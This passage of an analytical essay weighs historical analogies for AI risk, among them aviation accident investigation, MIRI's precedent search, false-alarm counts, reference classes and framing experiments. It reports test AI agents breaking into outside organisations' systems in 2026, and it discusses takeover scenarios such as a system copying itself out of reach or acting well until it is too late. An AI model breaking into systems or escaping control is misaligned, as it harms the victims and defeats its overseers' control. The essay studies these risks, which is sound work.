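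An AI treaty also has less room to start weak. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too mild to save the ozone layer, but the damage built up over decades, so governments had time to strengthen the treaty. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica some decades later. An AI treaty that started equally mild would work only if governments strengthened it before the dangerous developments occurred.

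### How flying became safer

Air travel is the usual example of learning from failure. Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight, according to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT. Between 2018 and 2022, the figure was one in 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Better engines, navigation and training account for some of the improvement, so the figures do not measure what investigation alone achieved.

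Under an international rule, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise regulators as well as airlines. It can only recommend changes, and regulators decide whether to require them.

The British Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how accident investigation works and that more people can die before investigators find the cause. One Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, killing 35 people. The airline grounded the aircraft, made changes to deal with every cause that engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March. In April another Comet broke up in the same way, killing 21. Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the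 pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The test showed that repeated pressurisation wore out the cabin much sooner than its designers had calculated, and manufacturers everywhere could use the result.

Airlines also learn from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In 1976 the US authorities set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA because pilots did not trust the regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names from reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has since collected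 more than two million reports.

Accident investigation depends on failures being frequent, bounded and traceable. Frequency matters because investigators learn slowly from rare events. An aircraft that crashes once in five million flights and one that crashes once in 500,000 would both almost certainly complete a thousand flights without crashing, so safety experts study near misses, which are much more common. Failures must also be bounded, so that enough people and aircraft remain to benefit from the findings, and traceable, so that investigators can connect the wreckage to a cause and check every aircraft of that type for it.

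Even with all three, people do not always learn in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator estimated that about 15 more crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash came less than five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

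### Investigating AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that went back to April. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, published reports on the OpenAI case.

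People contained these failures, and everyone involved was still there to investigate. The failures were also partly traceable, because the agents had left a large written record of their messages to one another. This record served somewhat like a flight recorder, but it is less reliable. A flight recorder measures an aircraft's speed whatever the pilots say, while an agent's messages may leave out part of what led it to act.

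Failures of this kind are also hard to count. A missing airliner is obvious, but Anthropic's cases took months to come to light. The organisations best placed to notice an incident are often the developer and the victim, but the developer may be embarrassed by it and the victim may not know that an AI system was responsible.

Another difference, which seems harder to remove, is that AI companies replace their leading models within months, while airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Investigators could learn about every Comet from a crack in one, but what they learn about one AI model's behaviour may not apply to its successor. Findings about a model's surroundings, such as how companies isolate their tests and how quickly staff notice that something has gone wrong, should stay useful for longer.

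Governments could fill most of the institutional gaps in AI accident investigation. They could set up an investigation board with a legal right to evidence, which METR, as a private non-profit, does not have. They could require companies to keep records of what their agents did and to report near misses as well as break-ins. They could also protect employees who report a problem, and have a body other than the regulator receive the reports, as NASA does for pilots. None of this requires an international agreement or a new scientific discovery, so accident investigation is the easiest of the three mechanisms for a single country to copy.

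### Whether small failures will teach enough in time

Some people find the record of 2026 reassuring. AI systems misbehaved in ways that did limited damage, outsiders investigated, and companies paused and added safeguards. They expect that more capable systems will continue to fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones, and that people will correct the causes as they appear.

The usual reply is that the first severe loss of control may be impossible to reverse. A capable system might copy itself to computers that its operators cannot reach, or behave well until it was too late to stop it. In 2015, Grace thought AI and recombinant DNA were alike in this respect, because a mistake with either might be too terrible to learn from. She added that people can get useful feedback before a disaster if they can measure something tied to it. For example, someone who fears that climate change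 will halt an ocean current can monitor carbon dioxide levels while the current is still flowing. She found no strong example of such a measure for recombinant DNA or AI. The rate at which AI agents exceed their instructions might now serve as one, if researchers could show that a lower rate meant a lower chance of disaster. This is difficult to show when models recognise tests.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose that failures with a common cause arrive in random order, with $r$ small ones for every irreversible one on average, and that investigators need to see $k$ small ones before they can remove the cause. The chance that they see enough in time is

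$$\left(\frac{r}{r+1}\right)^k$$

because each of the next $k$ failures has to be a small one.

| Invented figures | Investigators need 5 small failures | Investigators need 2 small failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 small failures for each irreversible one | 78% | 91% |
| 2 small failures for each irreversible one | 13% | 44% |

Good investigation helps in both rows, and most where the danger is greatest. But even 91% would be a poor figure if the remaining 9% meant a permanent catastrophe. The formula assumes that $r$ is constant, but $r$ would fall if systems became capable enough to turn once-small failures into large ones, or learned to avoid the small failures that people notice.

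Some kinds of failure may not happen on a smaller scale first, so people would have to act before seeing any harm, as they have in the past. Biologists stopped certain experiments in 1974 without evidence that anyone had fallen ill, and the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone damage over Antarctica. Both precautions required little sacrifice, since the biologists' pause lasted seven months and people could still buy deodorant in another kind of can.

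## Choosing and counting past cases

Writers can get their facts right and still decide the answer by their choice of example. One who wants AI developers to be cautious can cite the American ban on CFC sprays in 1978, since the sprays did turn out to be harmful, while one who thinks people overreact can cite the biologists' pause of 1974, since the dangerous bacteria they feared never appeared.

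Adding more cases helps only if people choose them without regard to their outcomes. People also have to decide what counts as a success and how much each extra case adds to the others.

### MIRI's search for precedents

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, looked for past cases that might count against its own plans. It wanted to know how to decide what to do about AI several decades before it arrived. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, thought history might show that people can rarely influence a specific event far in the future with a narrowly targeted action. If so, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI would look unpromising, and improving how institutions make decisions in general would look better. He asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to make that objection as strong as he could.

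They promised in advance to publish their correspondence with only minor editing. As a result, the emails of Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, show how Sinick reached his verdicts as well as what they were. The two men listed people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on it. Their cases included:

- the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who predicted in 1896 that carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the climate
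- the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried in the mid-1930s to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction from Germany
- efforts to win the Cold War decades later, for example by educating gifted children
- the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about intelligent machines in 1960
- *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources
- a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety led by Norman Rasmussen
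- the Asilomar conference
- China's one-child policy
- a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India around 1980

### How the verdicts changed

Sinick first dismissed *The Limits to Growth* without reading it. Its authors were all young, two had not finished their doctorates, and they seemed to have overlooked that people replace scarce resources with others. He took the book as evidence against MIRI, whose staff were also young and inexperienced, and considered the question settled.

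Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had really been wrong. Two weeks later Sinick had read most of the book and changed his mind. The book discussed substitution at length. It made few firm predictions, and its main claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Sinick suspected that less careful writers on the same subject had damaged the book's reputation.

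Sinick's first verdict would have added a failed prediction to any count of past alarms. His second does not add a successful one, because nobody can yet check a conditional claim about 2100. Anyone who counts alarms from memory is likely to repeat his initial mistake.

Arrhenius could count as a success or a failure. Scientists still use his equation for how temperature depends on carbon dioxide, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good. If people had believed him and burned more coal to help humanity, they would have done harm, according to today's science. His case suggests that people can predict a physical effect a century ahead and still not know what to do about it, which is the part MIRI had asked about.

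In a 1960 paper, Wiener warned that machines might act destructively and too fast for people to stop them, which is close to what people now fear from AI. Sinick could not score this warning because it was not specific enough. He instead scored Wiener's prediction that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Wiener had lobbied union leaders about this danger. By 2013 little of what he predicted had happened, and Sinick judged that Wiener had been naive about how markets adjust.

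That may be a fair judgement of Wiener's economics, but it has little to do with his warning about machines. Researchers who need a clear outcome can easily end up replacing the prediction they care about with one they can score.

### Why several cases dropped out

Sinick set aside Szilard's secrecy because it required little foresight. Szilard had fled the Nazis, and anyone could see that a concentrated source of energy might make a weapon. The Cold War programmes were hard to use as a case because nobody could trace their effect on how the conflict ended. China's one-child policy was also hard to assess. The birth rate had already fallen from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.6 in 1980, and the policy had so many consequences that Sinick could not tell whether it had done good or harm overall.

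One economist said that the Indian think tank seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, and that people it had influenced then guided India through the financial crisis of 1991. That would have been a striking success, but Sinick could not find anyone to confirm the story. He read only a little about Asilomar, and he never got to asteroid defence or computer security, which were also on the list.

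Rasmussen's reactor study shows how much depends on which prediction a person picks. Muehlhauser and a colleague had once drafted a paragraph praising it for anticipating details of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Sinick pointed out that it ran to 21 volumes, so a few correct details were easy to find. It had also predicted one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation, and Three Mile Island happened after about 500. If the prediction had been right, the chance of at least one such accident by then would have been only

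$$1 - e^{-500/20{,}000} \approx 2.5\%$$

In the study's defence, it did not cover that type of reactor. Sinick thought MIRI could learn little from it, partly because the study made many small predictions instead of a few important ones.

Each exclusion was reasonable, but together they removed cases with slow or tangled effects, which most attempts to influence the distant future have. The three cases Sinick assessed were all published predictions, which are easier to check than a think tank's behind-the-scenes work. MIRI accepted that it could draw no confident conclusions from so few cases.

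### Cases that people remember

When Sinick's introduction to the project appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that many of the cases were famous for their prescience or impact, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list would be "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this was too strong and said that he and Muehlhauser were not simply counting successes and failures.

The effect could be large. Suppose people made 1,000 long-range predictions and 100 came true. If later generations remember half of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, they remember 50 successes and 45 failures. More than half of the remembered predictions came true, although only a tenth of all predictions did.

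People can also remember failures more readily than successes, if the failures are spectacular enough. Another reader suggested Albania's bunkers, on which the country spent billions of dollars to resist an invasion that never came. Few people remember the sensible precautions that other small countries took in the same years.

The first reader accepted that systematic differences between the successes and the failures might still be interesting. For example, the people who turned out right might have used several methods. Comparing the two groups works better than counting them, but only if the failures that people remember are typical. If people remember the silliest ones, good predictions will look easier to recognise in advance than they were. It would be safer to take every warning that some official body issued in a given decade, and only then find out what happened.

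### How many false alarms were false

The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001 and 2013) mostly cover false negatives, cases in which early warnings existed and nobody acted, as with lead in petrol. Such a collection shows that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but it can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors chose cases where they were.

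The agency looked for cases of the opposite kind but, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, found none strong enough to include in the first volume. It named Y2K, which people still dispute, as a possibility for later study.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the second volume, takes up the question using earlier research by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) into *regulatory false positives*, in which a government regulates a minor or non-existent risk. The researchers gathered 88 cases that had been described as false positives and judged only four genuine: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In each of the other cases, they found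 that the risk was real, that scientists still did not know, that the government had never regulated it, or that critics had misdescribed what was at stake.

Saccharin is an example of a genuine false alarm. Rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours, and from 1977 American law required a warning on products containing it. Researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that does not occur in people, and the requirement ended in 2000.

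The 88 cases do not show that 84 precautions were justified. In some of them, scientists still do not know whether the danger was real, and the sorting depended on the judgement of researchers who favour precaution. The cases are also a sample of complaints, so they can show that people who complain of false alarms are often wrong or premature, but not what share of all precautions proved unnecessary. They also leave out most of the scares that AI sceptics cite. The fear that elevators caused brain fever, for example, would not qualify because no government regulated elevators in response.

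### Asking experts for analogies in a fixed order

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether people can use past cases more reliably by following a five-step method, which they describe in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007).

1. An administrator describes the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. Each expert names similar situations from the past.
3. The expert rates how similar each one is.
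4. The expert says which of the listed outcomes each past situation would correspond to.
5. The administrator takes the forecast from the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

The last step matters because it stops the expert from reaching a conclusion first and then finding an analogy to fit it.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water, by asking experts what the parties had decided. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, or 60% if they could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make experts more accurate.

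This is some of the best evidence that analogies can improve a forecast, but it covers only eight conflicts, and the experts in the 60% group may simply have known more. All the experts chose from a list that contained the right answer, and more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. No such list exists for advanced AI, and nobody has direct experience of losing control of it.

Someone arguing about AI could still use the third step by writing down how similar each case is to AI, and why, before considering which conclusion it supports.

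### What ten quiet alarms are worth

Sceptics sometimes list alarms that came to nothing and infer that the alarm about AI will too. The simplest way to turn such a list into a probability is *Laplace's rule of succession*. If an outcome occurred in $s$ of $n$ past cases, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next one at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that, before seeing any evidence, every possible rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. For example, if ten alarms had passed without a catastrophe, the rule would give a chance of $1/12$, or about 8%, that the next one ends in catastrophe.

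This treats the ten alarms as independent, like ten tosses of a coin. They might all concern chemicals that the same agencies tested in the same way. If so, they resemble one another and together say less than ten unrelated alarms would. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a correlated group is worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two cases. If it is 0.5, the ten alarms are worth $10/5.5$, or about 1.8 independent ones. The table puts such values into Laplace's rule as a rough illustration, since nobody designed the rule for fractions of a case.

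| Correlation between the ten alarms (invented) | Independent cases they are worth | Chance of catastrophe next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% |

Adding more cases provides little extra evidence when the cases are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand alarms provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones.

The 26% figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk from AI. Laplace's rule gives 50% with no cases at all, and a short record leaves the answer close to that arbitrary starting point. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, instead assumes that rates near 0 and 100% are more likely than those in between. For ten independent alarms, that assumption gives 4.5%, compared with 8% under Laplace's rule.

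Estimates also depend on what counts as one case. Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction, and gets results from 0.6% to 6.3%. Working backwards from these results gives roughly 80 past inventions for the lowest estimate and roughly 7 for the highest. One would expect about that much difference between counting the same inventions singly and counting them in broad categories.

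Extinction raises a further problem because no surviving observer can have it in their record. If 1,000 civilisations each took ten gambles, each with a 10% chance of extinction, about 349 would survive, and their historians would all record ten gambles and no extinction. If each gamble carried a 1% risk instead, about 904 would survive, with the same record. Philosophers disagree about how much weight survivors should give to their survival, but survivors cannot treat their own past as a fair sample. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive, such as industrial accidents.

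### Which class AI belongs to

A forecaster also has to decide which reference class AI belongs to. Freitas-Groff tries several and, for most of them, works out a figure comparable to the chance that AGI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
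| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways to get an overall chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and calls the exercise rough. Some rows measure something other than extinction. For example, faulty brakes are a serious defect in a car, but the car's maker and most of its drivers survive.

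Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a fair answer, because someone who puts the risk at 5% is probably thinking of AI as something like a new species, and once that is clear, they can defend the comparison or give it up.

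Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, complain that people who group cases together rarely say why, beyond a general likeness. They propose a *counterfactual resiliency check*, which asks whether a pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They apply it to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that the timing of past revolutions, such as farming and industry, predicts the next one. Industry would have come later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, and a pattern that depends on the location of coal is a weak guide to when AI will arrive.

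### Whether AI spreads like electricity

A lively dispute over reference classes began in April 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. They say both utopians and pessimists tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to a summary on the law review site Jotwell, they think powerful technologies pass through three stages. Researchers invent something, such as a new language model. Companies turn it into a useful product, such as a tool for legal research. Then law firms adopt it, and this last stage, *diffusion*, is slow.

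In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly. Neither a disappointing new model nor a brilliant one therefore tests their view. They also warn that people with access to a tool may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had only about 200 million.

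Surveys of how many people use AI can mislead in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included using software to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Adoption may have sped up since then.

Even gradual adoption can be quick by historical standards. To use invented figures, if 20% of firms used AI today and the share rose by half a percentage point a month, half would use it in five years.

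That would be much faster than the spread of electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, almost forty years after the first central power stations opened. The resiliency check suggests why AI might spread faster. If wires had already reached every factory in 1882, motors would have spread sooner, though owners would still have had to rebuild their factories around them. AI had the infrastructure it needed from the start, since nearly every office already had computers and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has removed one source of delay, but think it has sped up diffusion only slightly.

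Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI that improved itself would become superintelligent, because a better technical design would not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying it. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near that point.

Slow adoption by ordinary firms is weaker evidence about AI's dangers than about its economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this leaves many chances to intervene. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. If a test with a route to the internet counts as deployment, then deployment can happen before any customer adopts the system.

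The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, saying that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems right, because how fast a technology spreads does not determine what it does afterwards. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, place AI in yet another class, social technologies, and mock writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

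### Thirteen risks and their precedents

Other writers compare AI with things that act for themselves, such as armies, companies and invading species. The economist James Miller assembled the largest collection of these comparisons in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026). He describes thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. The table shows five of these ways, with what would have to be true of AI for the precedent to apply.

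| Risk | One of Miller's precedents | What would have to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable newcomer takes over | Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force and local allies | AI systems could win allies and hold resources |
| Hired power turns on its employer | The Janissaries, slave soldiers whom Ottoman sultans raised to be loyal, killed sultans who tried to reform | AI systems would have aims separate from their operators' |
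| A system meets its target but defeats the purpose | Soviet factories with quotas by weight made a few huge, useless nails | Developers would reward something other than what they want |
| Failure outpaces supervision | Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes | Operators could not stop the system in time |
| Nobody can afford to switch it off | The internet still routes traffic with an insecure method from 1989 | Essential services would depend on AI and lack a substitute |

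The third risk is the best supported. Miller finds the same pattern in school tests, police statistics and Chinese milk production, where producers added a toxic chemical that made watered-down milk pass a protein test. These cases have little in common except a target that differed from its purpose, and an AI system needs no human motives to exploit that difference. The story of the giant nails may not be true, since it is best known from a cartoon in a Soviet satirical magazine. The Janissaries are a weaker precedent because they had pay and privileges to defend and ties to Istanbul, and nobody knows whether AI systems would develop anything equivalent.

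Miller wants to show that fears about AI resemble things that have happened, and one good precedent per risk is enough for that. But he also concludes that humanity is taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed". To support this, he would need to know how often people in those roles came to harm. A list of ten mutinies would look the same whether 5% or 90% of hired armies mutinied. His examples of mercenaries leave out the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506 without trying to seize the papacy. In a reply to a reader, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

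He also acknowledges that he wrote it with extensive help from AI and could not have produced it alone. If AI makes precedents this easy to collect, a long list of them is even weaker evidence that a case is strong than it used to be, and a sceptic could produce an equally long list of feared harms that never happened.

### When "AI is different" is a fair reply

People who worry about AI often dismiss an inconvenient precedent by saying that AI is different. Some sceptics argue, for example, that people can control AI because rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The usual reply is that these people had human goals and limited power, and a superintelligent system would not. When sceptics point out that computing hardware takes years to build and limits how fast AI can improve, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the limit.

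Critics say that setting past cases aside because advanced AI will be different makes an argument impossible to refute. Nobody has specified the future system in detail, so people making the argument can always say it will differ in whatever way they need. Evidence from present AI can't refute the claim either, because it is about a more capable system that does not yet exist. The critics think this helps explain why well-informed people who agree on the facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

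They have identified a real fault, but "AI is different" is sometimes true. The fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is poor evidence that AI will not, because AI has an obvious means of doing so and they had none. The reply is fair when the person making it specifies which step in the old mechanism would fail and what evidence would show that it had failed. Someone who says only that "a superintelligence would find a way" has not specified either.

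The history of slavery does not clearly favour the sceptics. Miller's catalogue includes the Mamluks, whom Egypt's rulers bought as boys and trained as elite cavalry, and who then took over the state. Mamluks and farm labourers were both slaves, but only the Mamluks held the weapons, forts and treasury. This suggests asking what AI systems control, however alien their minds are.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI still follows the pattern of earlier technologies:

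- whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform
- whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years, or change overwhelms them within months

These tests are vague in places, but both sides can use them to make predictions that could be proven wrong. For example, someone who says AI is different could say which test they expect it to fail first, and by when.

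### Using several comparisons at once

Makrehchi also thinks no single comparison is enough. He likens AI to nuclear technology because its worst outcomes could be irreversible, to the Industrial Revolution because it reorganises work, and to the personal computer and the internet because it continues their spread. All three comparisons can hold at once because they describe different features.

He adds that history offers no example of a change so abrupt that institutions never caught up. He lists the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492 among the nearest candidates, but says states and markets absorbed it. Miller cites the conquest of the Aztecs, part of the same events, as a takeover from which the losers never recovered. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first is about the world that remained after the Aztec empire was gone. Surveys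 of how societies coped with upheaval usually cover only the societies that survived it.

It makes more sense to use each past case for the question on which its mechanism carries over than to average cases that concern different questions. Averaging a nuclear comparison about catastrophe with an industrial one about wages, for example, would not answer either question. There is some evidence for combining forecasts of the same event. In his notes on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, Sinick recorded that the average of several experts' forecasts is about 15–20% more accurate than the typical expert's.

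To get a single probability, one can still average the estimates from classes that address the same outcome, but the result depends heavily on the method. For example, Freitas-Groff has figures of 6.7% for new species and 0.005% for known threats. Their ordinary average is about 3.3%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.2%. An average that gives the new species figure only a tenth of the weight is about 0.7%. Choosing among these methods requires knowing whether advanced AI is more like a rival species or an asteroid, which can't be learned by counting more cases within either class.

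## How a poor comparison sways people and policy

People who compare AI with an earlier technology usually think of one past case and then notice how it resembles AI. They have rarely searched through history for the best match. Psychologists have tested which cases people think of and whether a badly chosen one changes their decisions.

### Useful comparisons that people miss

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students found it unaided.

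Other students first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups along many roads at once. The same approach solves the doctor's tumour problem, but only around 30% of the story's readers solved it when nobody suggested a connection. About three quarters solved it when given a hint to use the story. The story therefore raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points without a hint and about 65 with one, though the figures varied between experiments.

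A fortress doesn't look like a hospital, which helps explain why students missed the connection. Dedre Gentner and her colleagues later found that a new story mostly reminds people of earlier ones with similar characters and settings, even though the same people judge that stories with similar causes make sounder comparisons.

A programmer who worries about AI will easily think of Y2K, because it also involved computers, but may never think of saccharin or the Janissaries, even if one of them fits the question better.

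### Irrelevant reminders of past wars

A past case can also influence people who don't realise they are using it. Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), where students advised the US government on an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. The important facts were the same for everyone, but some incidental details differed. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War.

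Students whose version of the crisis contained reminders of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention. But when Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave similar answers. The reminders seem to have affected the students' advice but not their stated view of the comparison.

This was a classroom exercise, and real officials would have had much more information. Still, it gives some reason to choose names carefully. Some people have called for a "Manhattan Project for AI" and others for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. If officials read the same plan under both names and preferred different budgets or levels of secrecy, they would be responding to the name rather than to any argument.

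### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, from 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast attacking the city and another described it as a virus, but the statistics were identical. In one experiment, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed more law enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. Hardly anyone said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

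A difference of 17 percentage points is large for one word, but a majority in both groups favoured enforcement. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version with no metaphor and, in two of them, asking people for their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed since their first experiments. They updated their materials and found an effect again.

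An effect that depends on up-to-date answer choices is probably real in some conditions but too fragile to support the claim that metaphors control what people think about policy.

### Metaphors for AI

Recent experiments on AI have had similar results. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. For each topic, half the readers got a version with human-like language, such as a passage about how models "think", where the other half read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI.

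The researchers compared the results using *Bayes factors*:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the text has an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{the text has no effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can give evidence that an effect is absent. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

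Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI, one of which likened its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change. The result on safety testing is less firm than the one on society because people answered different questions before and after reading, always in the same order, so the questions may have caused some of the change. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the nuclear comparison from that of everything else in the articles.

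Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's claims may matter more than its style. They measured only immediate effects, so years of reading about machines that "think" might still change people's views.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on communication, reports more success with the metaphor of AI as an amplifier. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. In the institute's survey experiments, the amplifier metaphor made people more likely to reject the idea that AI is always accurate and objective.

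The study's design makes its results hard to interpret. According to the *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 7,867 American adults took part between July 2022 and March 2023. The comparison group read no message, and one amplifier message began by stating that AI can amplify bias in society, so its readers might have learned this just as well from a plain sentence. The institute also gave some weight to results that would occur by chance one time in ten. If a message had no effect on any of 20 measures, about two would still pass that test.

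Two other studies fit the view that content matters more than imagery. In a national survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), people gave their own metaphors for AI. Those who called it a friend, a teacher or a library tended to trust it more, but metaphors explained only an additional 3% of the variation in trust after accounting for age, AI use and similar factors. People who already trust AI may also be more inclined to call it a friend.

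Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, describes strategically chosen metaphors as highly persuasive and sorts them into 49 types, using a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies. One of Stone's examples is the AI "race", a metaphor that Stone says draws attention to speed and away from safety. This effect is plausible, but Stone did not test it, and governments that fear losing to a rival would hurry whatever they called the contest.

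### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

A survey experiment tests members of the public for a few minutes, whereas officials may argue over a comparison for months. In his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how three comparisons affected decisions by President Lyndon Johnson's government in 1965 to begin a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam and then send large numbers of ground troops to the South. He used declassified papers and interviews with former officials.

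| Comparison | What had happened | Lesson for Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went on to take more | Resist aggression early |
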